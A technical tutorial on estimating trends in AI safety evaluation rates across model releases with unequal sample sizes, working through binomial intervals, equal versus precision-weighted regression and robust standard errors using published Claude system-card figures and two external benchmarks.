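# Estimating trends in AI safety evaluation rates when sample sizes differ between releases

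## The rates, the samples and the trend line

AI developers test each new model on large sets of requests before releasing it, and they publish the results as percentages. Two of these recur in their safety documents. The harmful-output rate is the share of harmful requests where the model's response helped with the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declined to answer. To judge whether models are improving, a reader can fit a straight line through the rates of successive releases (published versions of a model) and see whether it rises or falls.

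The points on such a line come from different amounts of testing. A developer may grade 60,000 responses from one model and 30,000 from the next, and fewer than a hundred on some of the more laborious tests. The smaller the sample, the further the published rate is likely to be from the true one. Statisticians have several established ways of fitting a line to points of unequal reliability, but applied to the same published table, these can produce trends that differ in size and even in direction.

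### How closely a sample fixes a rate

Suppose testers collect n responses to harmful requests, and y of them help with the harm. The measured rate is y/n, so 12 harmful responses in 1,000 is a rate of 1.2%. Another 1,000 requests of the same kind might well yield 9 or 14 harmful responses. The testers want to know the true rate, p, which they would find if they could test forever. The difference between the measured rate and p is the sampling error. Nobody can observe it directly, but its typical size depends only on n and p, provided that each response is independent of the others.

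The derivation is short. Score a response 1 if it helped with the harm and 0 if it did not. The score has mean p, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, so y, the sum of n scores, has variance np(1 − p). Dividing y by n to get a rate divides the variance by n²:

variance of the rate = p(1 − p)/n

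This is called the binomial variance because y follows a binomial distribution. Its square root is the standard error. Since p is unknown, testers use the measured rate instead. The independence is an idealisation because, for example, translations of one prompt tend to draw similar responses.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it, and the number after the ± sign is half its width. The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which approximates the spread of measured rates well in large samples and has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. If testers drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, grants that this differs from a 95% probability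 that a particular interval contains the true rate, but considers the distinction largely irrelevant to practical decisions.

For a measured rate of 1%, which is about the level of the figures used further on, the interval narrows with n as follows.

| Responses (n) | Harmful responses (y) | Half-width, percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 1.95 | below 0% to 2.95% |
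| 1,000 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.38% to 1.62% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.80% to 1.20% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many responses, and making it ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many. A tester with 10,000 responses from each release can easily tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate, but can't reliably do so with only 100.

The formula also fails in the top row. A rate cannot be negative, so an interval that extends below zero is a sign that the sample has too few events for the normal approximation to work. This happens in published tables too. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the document published alongside the model, lists an over-refusal rate of 0.02% ± 0.04%.

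The half-width depends on the rate as well as on n, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%. At n = 10,000, a rate of 50% has a half-width of 0.98 points, five times that of a 1% rate. So two half-widths alone don't show which release had the larger sample.

### The slope

To fit a trend, number the releases 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write the line as

rate = a + b × release number

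Here a is the fitted rate for release 0, and b is the slope, the change in the rate per release. If four releases had harmful-output rates of 2.0%, 1.7%, 1.4% and 1.1%, the slope would be −0.3 percentage points per release. If the horizontal axis shows dates instead of release numbers, the slope is the change per month or per year. For both the harmful-output rate and the over-refusal rate, a negative slope means improvement.

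Real rates sit some distance above or below the line, and each of these vertical distances is a residual. Fitting means choosing a and b to keep the residuals small taken together, usually by minimizing the sum of their squares. A line that passes closer to one point often passes further from another, so fitting involves a trade-off between residuals, and how that trade-off is made determines how much each release affects the line. Sampling error in the rates carries over to the slope, so the slope also has a confidence interval. If that interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no change.

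### Four Claude releases

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, has a table of results for several recent models on one test, each with a ± figure. The test uses single harmful requests, with no follow-up, covering 16 areas of the company's usage policy in seven languages. An earlier card, for the Claude 4 models of May 2025, gives examples of such requests, including one about how to develop ransomware that spreads through a corporate network and another about how best to injure protesters. At that time, Anthropic used an automatic grader to decide whether a response was harmful.

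Anthropic reports results for each model in two conditions. In the first, testers use the bare model through the API, the interface for software developers. In the second, they add the instructions the model receives on claude.ai, the consumer chat service. The rates here come from the second condition. Neither condition includes the live monitoring Anthropic adds in production, so the rates describe the model with its instructions, not the whole product.

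Anthropic reports harmless response rates, the share of requests where the response did not facilitate the harm. Subtracting these from 100% gives the harmful-output rates, and the half-widths stay the same.

| No. | Release | Harmless response rate | Harmful-output rate | Half-width, points | Thinking | Recovered n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.79% | 1.21% | 0.09 | on and off | about 57,000 |
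| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.51% | 1.49% | 0.14 | on only | about 29,000 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.20% | 0.80% | 0.07 | on and off | about 62,000 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 98.54% | 1.46% | 0.14 | on only | about 28,000 |

The last column is a calculation from the published figures. If the half-width h is 1.96 standard errors, then h = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and solving for n gives

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/h)²

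with p and h both written as fractions. For Fable 5, 1.96/0.0014 is 1,400, whose square is 1.96 million. Multiplying by 0.0149 × 0.9851 leaves about 28,800 responses, of which some 430 were harmful. The same steps imply about 690 harmful responses for Opus 4.8, 500 for Sonnet 5 and 410 for Opus 5.

Rounding makes these sample sizes less precise than they look. Sonnet 5's half-width of 0.07 could be anything from 0.065 to 0.075, which puts n between 54,000 and 72,000. The range for Opus 4.8 is 51,000 to 64,000, so the two releases may have had the same sample size. The ranges for Fable 5 and Opus 5 are 27,000 to 31,000 and 26,000 to 30,000, so rounding can't explain the gap between that pair and the others.

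### Why the samples differ

The gap comes from the "thinking" setting, which makes a model reason at length before it answers. Users can switch it off on some models but not others. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic explains that the published figure is an aggregate across both settings where a model offers both, and covers thinking alone where thinking is always on. At that point, Opus and Sonnet models offered both settings, while Fable and Mythos models always used thinking. (Mythos 5 is missing from the running data because it is not available on claude.ai.) According to Anthropic, Opus 5 offers both settings on the API but only thinking on claude.ai, so its group depends on where it is used.

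If every prompt goes to the model once per thinking setting, a model whose thinking can't be turned off produces half as many responses. Opus 5 allows a check within a single model. Its API rate of 3.66% ± 0.16 implies about 53,000 responses across both settings, compared with 28,000 on claude.ai with thinking on. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports the two settings separately and combined, and the formula gives about 2,770 responses without extended thinking, 2,760 with it and 5,600 for both.

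The over-refusal rates in the Opus 5 card mostly agree. On claude.ai, they imply about 58,000 responses each for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and 28,000 for Opus 5. Fable 5 is the exception, at about 38,000, or at least 33,000 after allowing for rounding.

The number of languages tested also changes n from one card to the next. The 2025 tests of Opus 4.1 were in English only. Anthropic ran the same prompts in six languages, including English, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the 2026 cards add Hindi as a seventh. Computation affects n too. A conversation of up to 15 turns takes far more computation than a single reply, and Anthropic reports that each multi-turn evaluation of Sonnet 4.5 had only 50 to 100 exchanges, so confidence interval half-widths of several percentage points are normal for these evaluations.

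The reason for a difference in sample size is sometimes unclear. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives a harmful-output rate of 5.33% ± 0.73 on the API, which would correspond to about 3,600 responses. The claude.ai figure for the same model corresponds to about 28,000. The table includes no explanation for the wider API interval.

### What the ± sign means

All the recovered sample sizes depend on the assumption that ± marks a 95% interval, but the caption of the table in the Opus 5 card does not define the symbol. The assumption needs checking because many developers plot one standard error instead, which makes the bar about half as long. Arawjo found this in almost all the recent developer charts he looked at, often without a clear label. He gives Anthropic as one example of unclear labelling, because a note on some of its benchmark results mentions bootstrap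 sampling (re-drawing from the data at random to see how much a result varies) but does not make clear what the bars show. In the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic does label the error bars on several charts as 95% confidence intervals, but the tables of harmless response rates in the same document have no such label.

Two pieces of indirect evidence favour the 95% reading. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic calls the difference between 99.29% ± 0.22 and 98.76% ± 0.29 statistically significant. The difference is 0.53 points. For independent samples the uncertainties combine as √(0.22² + 0.29²), which is 0.36. If that is a 95% half-width, the difference clears it comfortably. If it is a standard error, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. (A comparison that matched the two models prompt by prompt could have reached significance anyway, so this is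 not decisive.)

The better evidence comes from the multi-turn tests of Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic discloses the sample. Testers ran each of 93 test cases 10 times across 10 risk areas, which makes 930 conversations, or an average of 93 per area. The card gives five failure rates with half-widths: 4% ± 4, 3% ± 3, 5% ± 4, 22% ± 8 and 13% ± 7. With n = 93, the formula for the half-width of a 95% interval, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), reproduces all five after rounding. One standard error would give 2, 2, 2, 4 and 3, which matches none of them. Reading the half-widths as 95% intervals is still an inference, since the areas may not all have had the average number of conversations, and these are not the single-turn results that make up the running data.

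The simple formula fails on some of Anthropic's older single-turn tables. In the Claude 4 card of May 2025, Anthropic refers to "tens of thousands of test prompts per model", yet the overall result for Claude Opus 4, 98.43% ± 0.30, implies only about 6,600 responses. The published interval is wider than binomial variance alone can explain, which would happen if Anthropic had allowed for related prompts. The Opus 4.5 card has the opposite discrepancy. Its half-widths for Opus 4.1 imply about 26,000 responses in one thinking setting and 35,000 in the other, but 131,000 overall, more than twice the sum. Rounding cannot explain that difference, so either the method of calculation changed between documents or some entries are wrong.

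The ± probably denotes a 95% interval, but Anthropic's cards do not establish this for the running data or show how the company computed the half-widths. The recovered n depends on assumptions about both. If ± is instead one standard error, every n shrinks by a factor of 1.96², or 3.84, to about 15,000, 7,500, 16,000 and 7,300. The ratios between releases stay the same, so this change would affect the absolute reliability of the points but not their relative reliability.

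### What the four points can stand for

The four models belong to three product classes, Opus, Fable and Sonnet. Anthropic presents Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and calls Fable 5 its most capable general-access model. The natural predecessor of Sonnet 5 is Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic uses as the comparison in the Sonnet 5 card. A line through all four models therefore mixes changes over time with differences between products. The line illustrates the method here, and its slope is not a finding about whether Claude models are becoming safer.

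The published rates can also change. In September, Anthropic restated Fable 5's claude.ai result as 99.54% ± 0.07, which gives a harmful-output rate of 0.46%, compared with 1.49% in the July table. Its only explanation for such differences was "routine evaluation updates". The running data use the July figures so that all four come from one table.

Even if every number is taken at face value, the slope depends on how much weight each release gets. Between the two releases with large samples, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, the rate falls from 1.21% to 0.80% over two releases, a slope of about −0.2 points per release. Between the two with small samples, Fable 5 and Opus 5, the rate is nearly flat, going from 1.49% to 1.46%. A statistician would use all four releases rather than discard half the data, but any method of fitting them gives each point a weight, whether the analyst chooses it or accepts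 the default.

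## Counting every release equally

Ordinary least squares, the default in most statistical software, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. With one point per release, this is an equal-weight fit, so a rate from 100 responses counts as much as a rate from 60,000. Economists and political scientists who have studied this choice give it more support than one might expect, given that it ignores known differences in reliability.

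### Fitting the four releases by hand

Write x for a release's number, y for its measured rate and x̄ for the average release number. The slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)y / Σ(x − x̄)²

where Σ means a sum over all releases. The four Claude releases have an average number of 1.5, so they sit at distances of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 from it, and the squares of these distances add up to 5. Dividing each distance by 5 gives the coefficient with which each rate enters the slope:

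b = −0.3 × 1.21 − 0.1 × 1.49 + 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 1.46 = +0.006

The fitted harmful-output rate is nearly flat, rising by 0.006 percentage points per release, because two differences almost cancel. Opus 5 is 0.25 points above Opus 4.8, which adds 0.075 to the slope, and Sonnet 5 is 0.69 points below Fable 5, which subtracts 0.069. Although the fit weights every squared residual equally, the first and last releases have three times as much influence on the slope as the middle two because they are further from the centre.

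Suppose the true line has slope β and each measured rate differs from the line by noise that averages zero. The four coefficients sum to zero, so the height of the line cancels out of b. Their products with the release numbers sum to 1, so b averages β over many repetitions. This holds for any sample sizes n, so a small sample makes the slope noisier but doesn't bias it. Any other weights fixed in advance would also give an unbiased slope, and whether equal weights are the best choice depends on the noise.

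### Two intervals for one slope

The fitted line starts at 1.231% and leaves these residuals.

| Release | Measured rate | Fitted rate | Residual, points | Half-width, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.21% | 1.231% | −0.021 | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.49% | 1.237% | +0.253 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80% | 1.243% | −0.443 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.46% | 1.249% | +0.211 | 0.14 |

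The usual interval for the slope comes from the residuals, whose squares add up to 0.305. A line can fit any two points perfectly, so the four points leave only two "degrees of freedom" for estimating noise. The estimated noise variance is therefore 0.305/2, or 0.153, which is a standard deviation of 0.39 points. Dividing the variance by 5, the sum of the squared distances, and taking the square root gives the slope a standard error of 0.175. Because a noise estimate with so few degrees of freedom is itself uncertain, the multiplier for a 95% interval comes from the t distribution and is 4.30 instead of 1.96, which makes the half-width 0.75 points per release.

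A second calculation uses only the half-widths for the four rates. If sampling error were the sole source of noise, the half-width of the slope would be

√(0.3² × 0.09² + 0.1² × 0.14² + 0.1² × 0.07² + 0.3² × 0.14²) = 0.05

The two results differ by a factor of 14. The larger multiplier accounts for a factor of about 2.2, and the rest comes from the residuals, which are far too large to come from sampling error alone. Sonnet 5 lies 0.44 points below the line, more than six times its half-width. The sampling variance of the four rates averages about 2% of the estimated noise variance, so nearly all the scatter would remain even if Anthropic had graded a million responses from each model.

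The ±0.05 interval is enough for summarising these four models, because unlimited testing would be unlikely to move the slope through their rates by more than that. Judging whether the company's releases tend to get safer requires the ±0.75 interval, because the next release will depart from the line by its own amount. The rate averages 1.24%, so this wider interval, from −0.75 to +0.76 points per release, is compatible with rapid improvement, rapid decline or neither.

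### Why a large sample may deserve little extra weight

When true rates scatter around the line, the variance of a measured rate has two parts:

total variance = between-release variance + p(1 − p)/n

More testing reduces only the sampling variance. Suppose the true rates vary between releases with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, close to the estimate above, which gives a between-release variance of 0.16. Adding the sampling variance brings the total to 0.161 for Sonnet 5 and 0.165 for Fable 5. The two rates should therefore get weights within about 2% of each other when estimating the trend. Weights based on sampling error alone would count Sonnet 5 four times as heavily as Fable 5.

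Dickens (1985), in *Error Components in Grouped Data*, made this argument about economic data. Economists often fit lines to averages for groups of people, such as the workers in an industry, and weight each average by the size of the group. This is the best procedure if individual errors are independent. Dickens argued that they usually aren't, because people who share an observed characteristic are likely to share unobserved ones too. In large groups the shared part of the error then dominates, so the averages are almost equally noisy before weighting, and weighting by size can create the unequal noise it was meant to remove. Responses from one release also share influences, including the model's training and instructions. The working paper's subtitle was *Why It's Never Worth Weighting*, which the published version of 1990 softened to *Is It Ever Worth Weighting?* Solon, Haider and Wooldridge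 (2015), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, later distinguished greater precision from other reasons for weighting, and cautioned that weighting sometimes doesn't improve precision where researchers assume it does.

Lewis and Linzer (2005), in *Estimating Regression Models in Which the Dependent Variable Is Based on Estimates*, used simulations to compare equal weights with weights based on sampling error alone. They fitted both to artificial data sets of 30 points with a known slope of 1, varying how much of the noise came from sampling and how unevenly the sampling error was spread across the points. Each combination of settings was run on 80,000 data sets. Equal weights gave the more accurate slope until sampling error made up about 80% of the noise variance, or about 90% in data sets of 500 points. When sampling error was a small part of the noise but very uneven, the weighted slopes had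 roughly twice the typical error of the unweighted ones.

Weighting also made the results look more certain than they were. In one setting, 70% of the noise variance was sampling error, and the largest sampling variance in a data set was on average 200 times the smallest. The typical error was 0.228 with weights and 0.211 without, even though those conditions should favor weighting. The average standard error from the weighted method was only 0.158.

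Sampling error makes up about 2% of the noise variance in the running data, far below the 80% threshold. The 2% is uncertain because four points give a poor estimate of the noise variance. But if the noise is roughly normal, the share would be only 8% even at the bottom of a 95% interval for that variance (0.04). An analyst can do better than either extreme by estimating the between-release variance and including it in the weights, though with samples this large the weights would be almost equal.

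A release may also have a larger sample for reasons unrelated to the trend. Sonnet 5's sample is about twice the size of Opus 5's, apparently only because of the thinking setting, which doesn't justify giving Sonnet 5 more weight. If weights were proportional to sample size, a developer that ran a test ten times on one model instead of once would multiply that model's weight by ten, even though it is still one release.

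### Robust standard errors in short series

When sample sizes differ, the equal-weight fit still gives an unbiased slope, but the usual standard error may be wrong. It pools all the residuals into a single noise variance, as if every release were equally noisy. Lewis and Linzer therefore recommend pairing equal weights with heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors, which allow the noise to differ between releases by using each release's own residual to estimate its noise. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies each squared residual by the square of that release's coefficient (0.3 or 0.1 here), adds up the results and takes the square root.

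A single squared residual is a very rough estimate of a variance. The errors average out over hundreds of points but not over four. The residuals are also too small on average because each point pulls the line toward itself. The strength of this pull is the point's leverage, the share of any change in its rate that passes into its own fitted value. With four evenly spaced releases, the leverage is 0.70 for the first and last and 0.30 for the middle two. If Opus 5's rate had been one point higher, the fitted line at that release would have risen by 0.7 points and the residual by only 0.3. Stata's *Heteroskedasticity robust standard errors* explains that a point with a leverage of 1 lies exactly on the line, so its residual is zero however noisy it is.

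Statisticians have devised three corrections, HC1 to HC3. SAS's regression manual, *The REG Procedure*, gives the formulas for HC2 and HC3. The corrections give very different results on the data in the running example.

| Standard error | Treatment of squared residuals | Result for the slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | pool them all | 0.17 |
| HC0 | use them as they are | 0.08 |
| HC1 | multiply by 4/2, releases over degrees of freedom | 0.12 |
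| HC2 | divide by (1 − leverage) | 0.13 |
| HC3 | divide by (1 − leverage)² | 0.22 |

An analyst who kept SAS's default, HC0, would report a standard error little more than a third of HC3's. Long and Ervin, whose simulation study in *The American Statistician* is the usual authority on the choice, recommend HC3 for up to 250 observations and found that it works well with as few as 25. A series of four to eight releases is much shorter than that. If all releases are equally noisy and evenly spaced, HC0's estimate of the slope's variance averages only a third of the true value with four releases and two thirds with eight. HC3 overestimates the variance by a factor of about three with four releases and one and a half with eight.

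HC3 isn't reliably cautious either. Dawson et al. (2015) note that in very small samples it can make effects appear significant too often. An estimate that is too large on average can still be far too small in a particular case, and in the running data almost 90% of the HC3 variance comes from Opus 5's residual. If that model had fallen on the fitted line, the HC3 standard error would have been a fraction of its current size. Since unequal sampling error contributes so little to the noise here, the usual standard error with the t multiplier is easier to defend.

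### Two published trends

Researchers who chart safety against release date often give every model equal weight. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 language models as the decision-making part of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received the same 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. An automatic judge decided whether each response violated at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. The violation rate, the share of responses judged to violate a principle, averaged 54.4% across models and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

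The paper measures the trend with rank correlation, which compares the order of the models by release date with their order by violation rate. It runs from −1 to 1, counts every model equally and measures how consistently newer models do better, but not by how many points. The correlation was −0.61 across all 72 models, −0.40 within proprietary models and −0.46 within open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The paper's chart also has an ordinary least squares line for each group, and these lines are roughly parallel, with the proprietary line lower throughout.

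Mean violation rates ranged from 13.5% for the Claude family to 80.7% for Llama. Rates fell consistently with release date for Claude and GPT models, while Gemini and Qwen had weaker or uneven trends. To separate release date from family and size, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a mixed model, a regression that gives each family its own starting level, to 45 open-weight models. At a given size, models released one standard deviation later had violation rates 13 points lower (95% interval 8.5 to 17.6). The estimated variation between families was zero once the regression included size and date, but they treat that result as suggestive because there were only four families. The trend remained when they modelled all 12,150 individual responses from those 45 models.

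Sample sizes were equal, so weighting by sample size would change nothing. Precision still varied with the rate. With 270 responses, the 95% confidence interval has a half-width of 6 points at a rate of 50% and 1.6 points at 98.1%. This matters little for the trend because the residuals in the mixed model have a standard deviation of about 15 points, and sampling error can account for at most 4% of their variance.

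A bigger concern is what counts as one release. The Llama family accounts for 17 of the 72 points and Claude for seven, and a version fine-tuned for medicine counts separately from its general-purpose counterpart. Weighting each model equally gives the most weight to whichever family has the most variants in the sample.

Phare, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, also has a published trend line. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Phare*, with results for 17 models on hallucination, social bias and harmful content. Giskard has since added more models, and its *Choosing safer LLMs* put the total at 71 in July 2026. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, which covers more than 50 models, plots scores against release date. The trend line has an R² of 0.00, so release date accounts for essentially none of the variation in the plotted scores. Overall, Giskard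 judges that newer models are generally safer, but sees no such progress on misinformation, factuality or resistance to jailbreaks that disguise a request by encoding it.

Giskard gives no sample sizes with its trend line. Its testers score models' responses to a prepared set of test cases, which suggests similar numbers for each model on a given task. If so, equal weighting makes little difference here too. The lack of a confidence interval matters more. With 50 models, an R² near zero is still compatible with a correlation of about 0.3 in either direction. The data in the running example also have an R² of 0.00, and they are compatible with almost any trend.

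### A tiny sample at the end of the series

Critics of equal weighting point to the first and last releases, where an error in the measured rate changes the slope most. If Anthropic had graded only 100 responses from Opus 5 and the model's true rate were 1.46%, each harmful response in the sample would move the measured rate by one percentage point and the slope by 0.3.

| Harmful responses out of 100 | Probability | Slope, points per release |
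| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 23% | −0.43 |
| 1 | 34% | −0.13 |
| 2 | 25% | +0.17 |
| 3 or more | 18% | +0.47 or higher |

A single response would determine whether the line rises or falls. The interval around the slope offers limited protection against this, because the last point has high leverage and so pulls the line toward itself, which keeps its residual small.

Defenders of equal weights can answer that a well-measured release at the end tilts the line too. Opus 5's rate rests on about 28,000 responses, yet dropping it changes the slope from +0.006 to −0.205 points per release. Precision weights would not remove that sensitivity, since it comes from real differences between models. This defense works as long as sampling error is small compared with those differences. If the between-release standard deviation is 0.4 points and the rate is near 1.5%, sampling error reaches the same size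 at about 900 responses. All four releases in the running data have far more responses than that, but the critics are right about a release with only 100.

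## Weighting each release by its precision

A natural remedy for a tiny sample is to give more weight to the rates that were measured more precisely. In a precision-weighted fit, each release's weight is one divided by the sampling variance of its rate, so doubling the half-width of the confidence interval cuts the weight to a quarter. If sampling error is the only thing that moves measured rates off a straight line, and the analyst knows the sampling variances, this fit provably gives a slope with the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate that is a weighted sum of the rates.

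### The weighted formulas

Write v for the sampling variance of a release's rate and w = 1/v for its weight, the definition in Penn State's *Nonconstant Variance and Weighted Least Squares*, a university course page. The fitted line has the a and b that make this sum as small as possible:

Σw(y − a − bx)²

Multiplying a squared residual by 1/v is the same as dividing the residual by its standard error before squaring it. Fable 5's half-width is twice as large as Sonnet 5's, so a residual of 0.2 points for Sonnet 5 adds four times as much to the sum as the same residual for Fable 5.

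At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero. The derivative for a gives Σw(y − a − bx) = 0, which rearranges to a = ȳ − bx̄. Here x̄ and ȳ are weighted means:

x̄ = Σwx/Σw and ȳ = Σwy/Σw

Putting this value of a into the second equation and solving for b gives

b = Σw(x − x̄)y / S, where S = Σw(x − x̄)²

This is the ordinary least squares formula when the weights are equal. Unequal weights shift x̄ toward the releases with the largest weights, so the line pivots about a different point.

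The standard error follows from the same expression. Each rate enters b multiplied by a coefficient c = w(x − x̄)/S. If the sampling errors are independent, the variance of b is Σc²v. Since wv = 1, each term c²v simplifies to w(x − x̄)²/S², and the terms add up to S/S². The variance of the slope is therefore 1/S, and

standard error of b = 1/√S

This standard error depends only on the sampling variances and the spacing of the releases, not on the residuals, so it is the same whether the points lie exactly on the line or far from it.

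### Why no other weights do better

The Gauss–Markov theorem states that when every point is equally noisy, ordinary least squares gives the slope estimate with the smallest variance among all linear unbiased estimates. A linear estimate is a sum of the rates, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. Alexander Aitken extended the theorem to unequal noise in 1935.

The proof takes a few lines. Let c be the coefficients of the precision-weighted fit and c + d those of any other unbiased fit. Because both fits are unbiased, each set of coefficients sums to zero and its products with the release numbers sum to 1, so Σd = 0 and Σdx = 0. The variance of the other slope is

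Σ(c + d)²v = Σc²v + 2Σcdv + Σd²v

The first term is 1/S, the variance of the precision-weighted slope. In the second term, cv equals (x − x̄)/S because the weight cancels the variance, so the term is 2Σd(x − x̄)/S, which is zero. The third term, Σd²v, can't be negative and is zero only if the two fits are identical. The variance of any other unbiased fit is therefore larger by Σd²v.

The theorem doesn't require normally distributed sampling errors, but if they are normal, the same weights also give the maximum-likelihood line. It does require the right ratios between the variances. Breheny illustrates this in the lecture slides *Weighted least squares* with data on how long people of different ages took to remove a bolt from an iron rod. The times vary more where they are longer. An equal-weight fit gives a slope of 0.034 with a standard error of 0.0018, while weights that fall as the variance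 rises give 0.029 with a standard error of 0.0013. When Breheny reversed the weights, so that the noisiest measurements counted most, the slope rose to 0.065 and the standard error to 0.0044.

### A small sample at the end or in the middle

The size of the gain depends on which release has the small sample. Suppose four releases all have a true harmful-output rate of 20%, and testers grade 1,000 responses from each of three releases but 100 from the other. At a 20% rate, 100 responses are enough for the normal approximation. The table gives the half-width of the slope's 95% interval for three ways of fitting the line.

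| Small sample | Equal weights | Small release left out | Precision weights | Equal ÷ precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First release | 2.49 points | 1.75 points | 1.60 points | 1.55 |
| Second release | 1.34 points | 1.15 points | 1.14 points | 1.17 |

The third and fourth positions mirror the second and first. The ratios in the last column would be the same at any other shared rate, because p(1 − p) cancels.

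The small release's position matters because the equal-weight slope multiplies the first rate by −0.3 and the second by −0.1, which multiplies their variances by 0.09 and 0.01. A rate estimated from a sample of 100 has ten times the variance of one estimated from a sample of 1,000, so the small release accounts for 89% of the slope's variance if it comes first and 34% if it comes second. Precision weighting shrinks its coefficient from −0.3 to −0.08 in the first position and from −0.1 to −0.01 in the second.

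When the first release has the small sample, weighting all releases equally gives a less precise trend estimate than dropping that release. The equal-weight interval is 1.55 times as wide as the precision-weighted one, so its variance is 2.4 times as large, and a precision-weighted fit could match the equal-weight fit with 41% of the responses from each release. A tester who paid for 3,100 responses and weighted the releases equally would in effect have wasted more than 1,800 of them.

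Weighting cannot replace the missing responses, though. If all four releases had 1,000 responses, the half-width would be 1.11 points. With precision weights, a small sample for the second release barely raises that figure, but a small sample for the first release raises it by 45%. To measure a trend on a limited testing budget, a developer should therefore spend it on the earliest and latest releases.

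Precision weights also keep a single response from changing whether the trend line slopes up or down. In the earlier case of 100 responses from Opus 5, weights based on its true rate of 1.46% would cut the effect of each harmful response on the slope from 0.3 points to about 0.001 points.

However, an analyst has only the measured rate, not the true one. If the measured rate is zero, the variance computed from it is also zero, and the weight is infinite. For example, in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 100% for several models on child-safety requests, with no half-width.

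### The four Claude releases

The published half-widths are all that is needed to fit the running data. Using 1/h² as the weight makes every weight smaller than 1/v by the same factor, 1.96², which leaves the slope unchanged and turns 1/√S into a half-width instead of a standard error. The weights are 123 for Opus 4.8, 51 for Fable 5, 204 for Sonnet 5 and 51 for Opus 5. The weighted mean release number is 1.43 and the weighted mean rate is 1.08%. The sum Σw(x − x̄)y comes to −34.1 and S to 454, so

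b = −34.1/454 = −0.075, with a half-width of 1/√454 = 0.047

The fitted harmful-output rate falls by 0.075 percentage points per release (95% interval −0.122 to −0.028), a slope 3.1 standard errors from zero. Taken at face value, this is a statistically significant improvement, although weighting the same four rates equally gave a slope of +0.006.

| Release | Share of weight | Coefficient, equal weights | Coefficient, precision weights | Residual from weighted line, points |
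| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | −0.300 | −0.388 | +0.025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.9% | −0.100 | −0.048 | +0.380 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.5% | +0.100 | +0.258 | −0.235 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.9% | +0.300 | +0.177 | +0.500 |

The change comes mainly from Sonnet 5, which has both the lowest rate and the largest weight. Its coefficient is more than two and a half times its value under equal weighting, so its 0.80% rate lowers the later part of the line much more. Opus 5, the newest release, has one of the two highest rates but 40% less influence than before. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 together hold three quarters of the weight, and the rate falls steeply between them. Without Sonnet 5, the precision-weighted slope through the other three releases is +0.086 ± 0.055, an apparently significant deterioration.

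Sonnet 5 has four times the weight of Fable 5 but only about twice the sample. The rest of the difference in weight comes from its lower rate, since p(1 − p) is smaller at 0.80% than at 1.49%. A release that tests low by luck therefore also gains weight, a bias that models of the counts are designed to avoid. Rounding also affects this slope more than the equal-weight slope. The rounding of Sonnet 5's half-width alone could put the slope anywhere between −0.084 and −0.067.

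The weights create this dependence on one model but add little precision. If sampling error were the only noise, the interval around the equal-weight slope would have a half-width of 0.052, and weighting would narrow it by only 10%. The gain is smaller than in the example with 100 responses because the samples here are more similar in size and the small ones are more evenly placed.

In the proof, the difference between the two slopes is Σdy, which has variance Σd²v under the same assumptions, so the slopes should be within 0.023 of each other in 95% of cases. They are 0.081 apart, which sampling error can't plausibly explain. A direct test of the residuals also rejects the assumption that sampling error is the only noise.

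### Two meanings of "weights" in software

The ±0.047 comes from treating the published sampling variances as known, as meta-analysis programs usually do. These programs combine results from separate studies, each with its own standard error, and their simplest setting reports 1/√S as the standard error of the slope.

General regression software usually treats weights differently. EViews' *Weighted Least Squares*, part of that program's user guide, describes the method for variances known "up to a positive scale factor", and JMP's *Weight Variable* calls the numbers "relative weights". The user specifies that one rate is four times as precise as another, but not how precise either is. The program then estimates the overall noise level from the residuals. In the version behind R's lm command, it computes

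s² = Σw(y − a − bx)² / (number of releases − 2)

and reports s/√S as the standard error. If the weights are true precisions and sampling error is the only noise, s² should be near 1 and the two standard errors should be similar. For the Claude releases, s² is about 60. The weighted residuals are nearly eight times as large as sampling error would make them, and lm stretches the standard error accordingly, from 0.024 to 0.186. The t multiplier for two degrees of freedom widens the interval further.

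| Treatment of weights | Slope | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known variances | −0.075 | 0.024 | 1.96 | −0.122 to −0.028 |
| Relative weights, as in lm | −0.075 | 0.186 | 4.30 | −0.88 to +0.73 |

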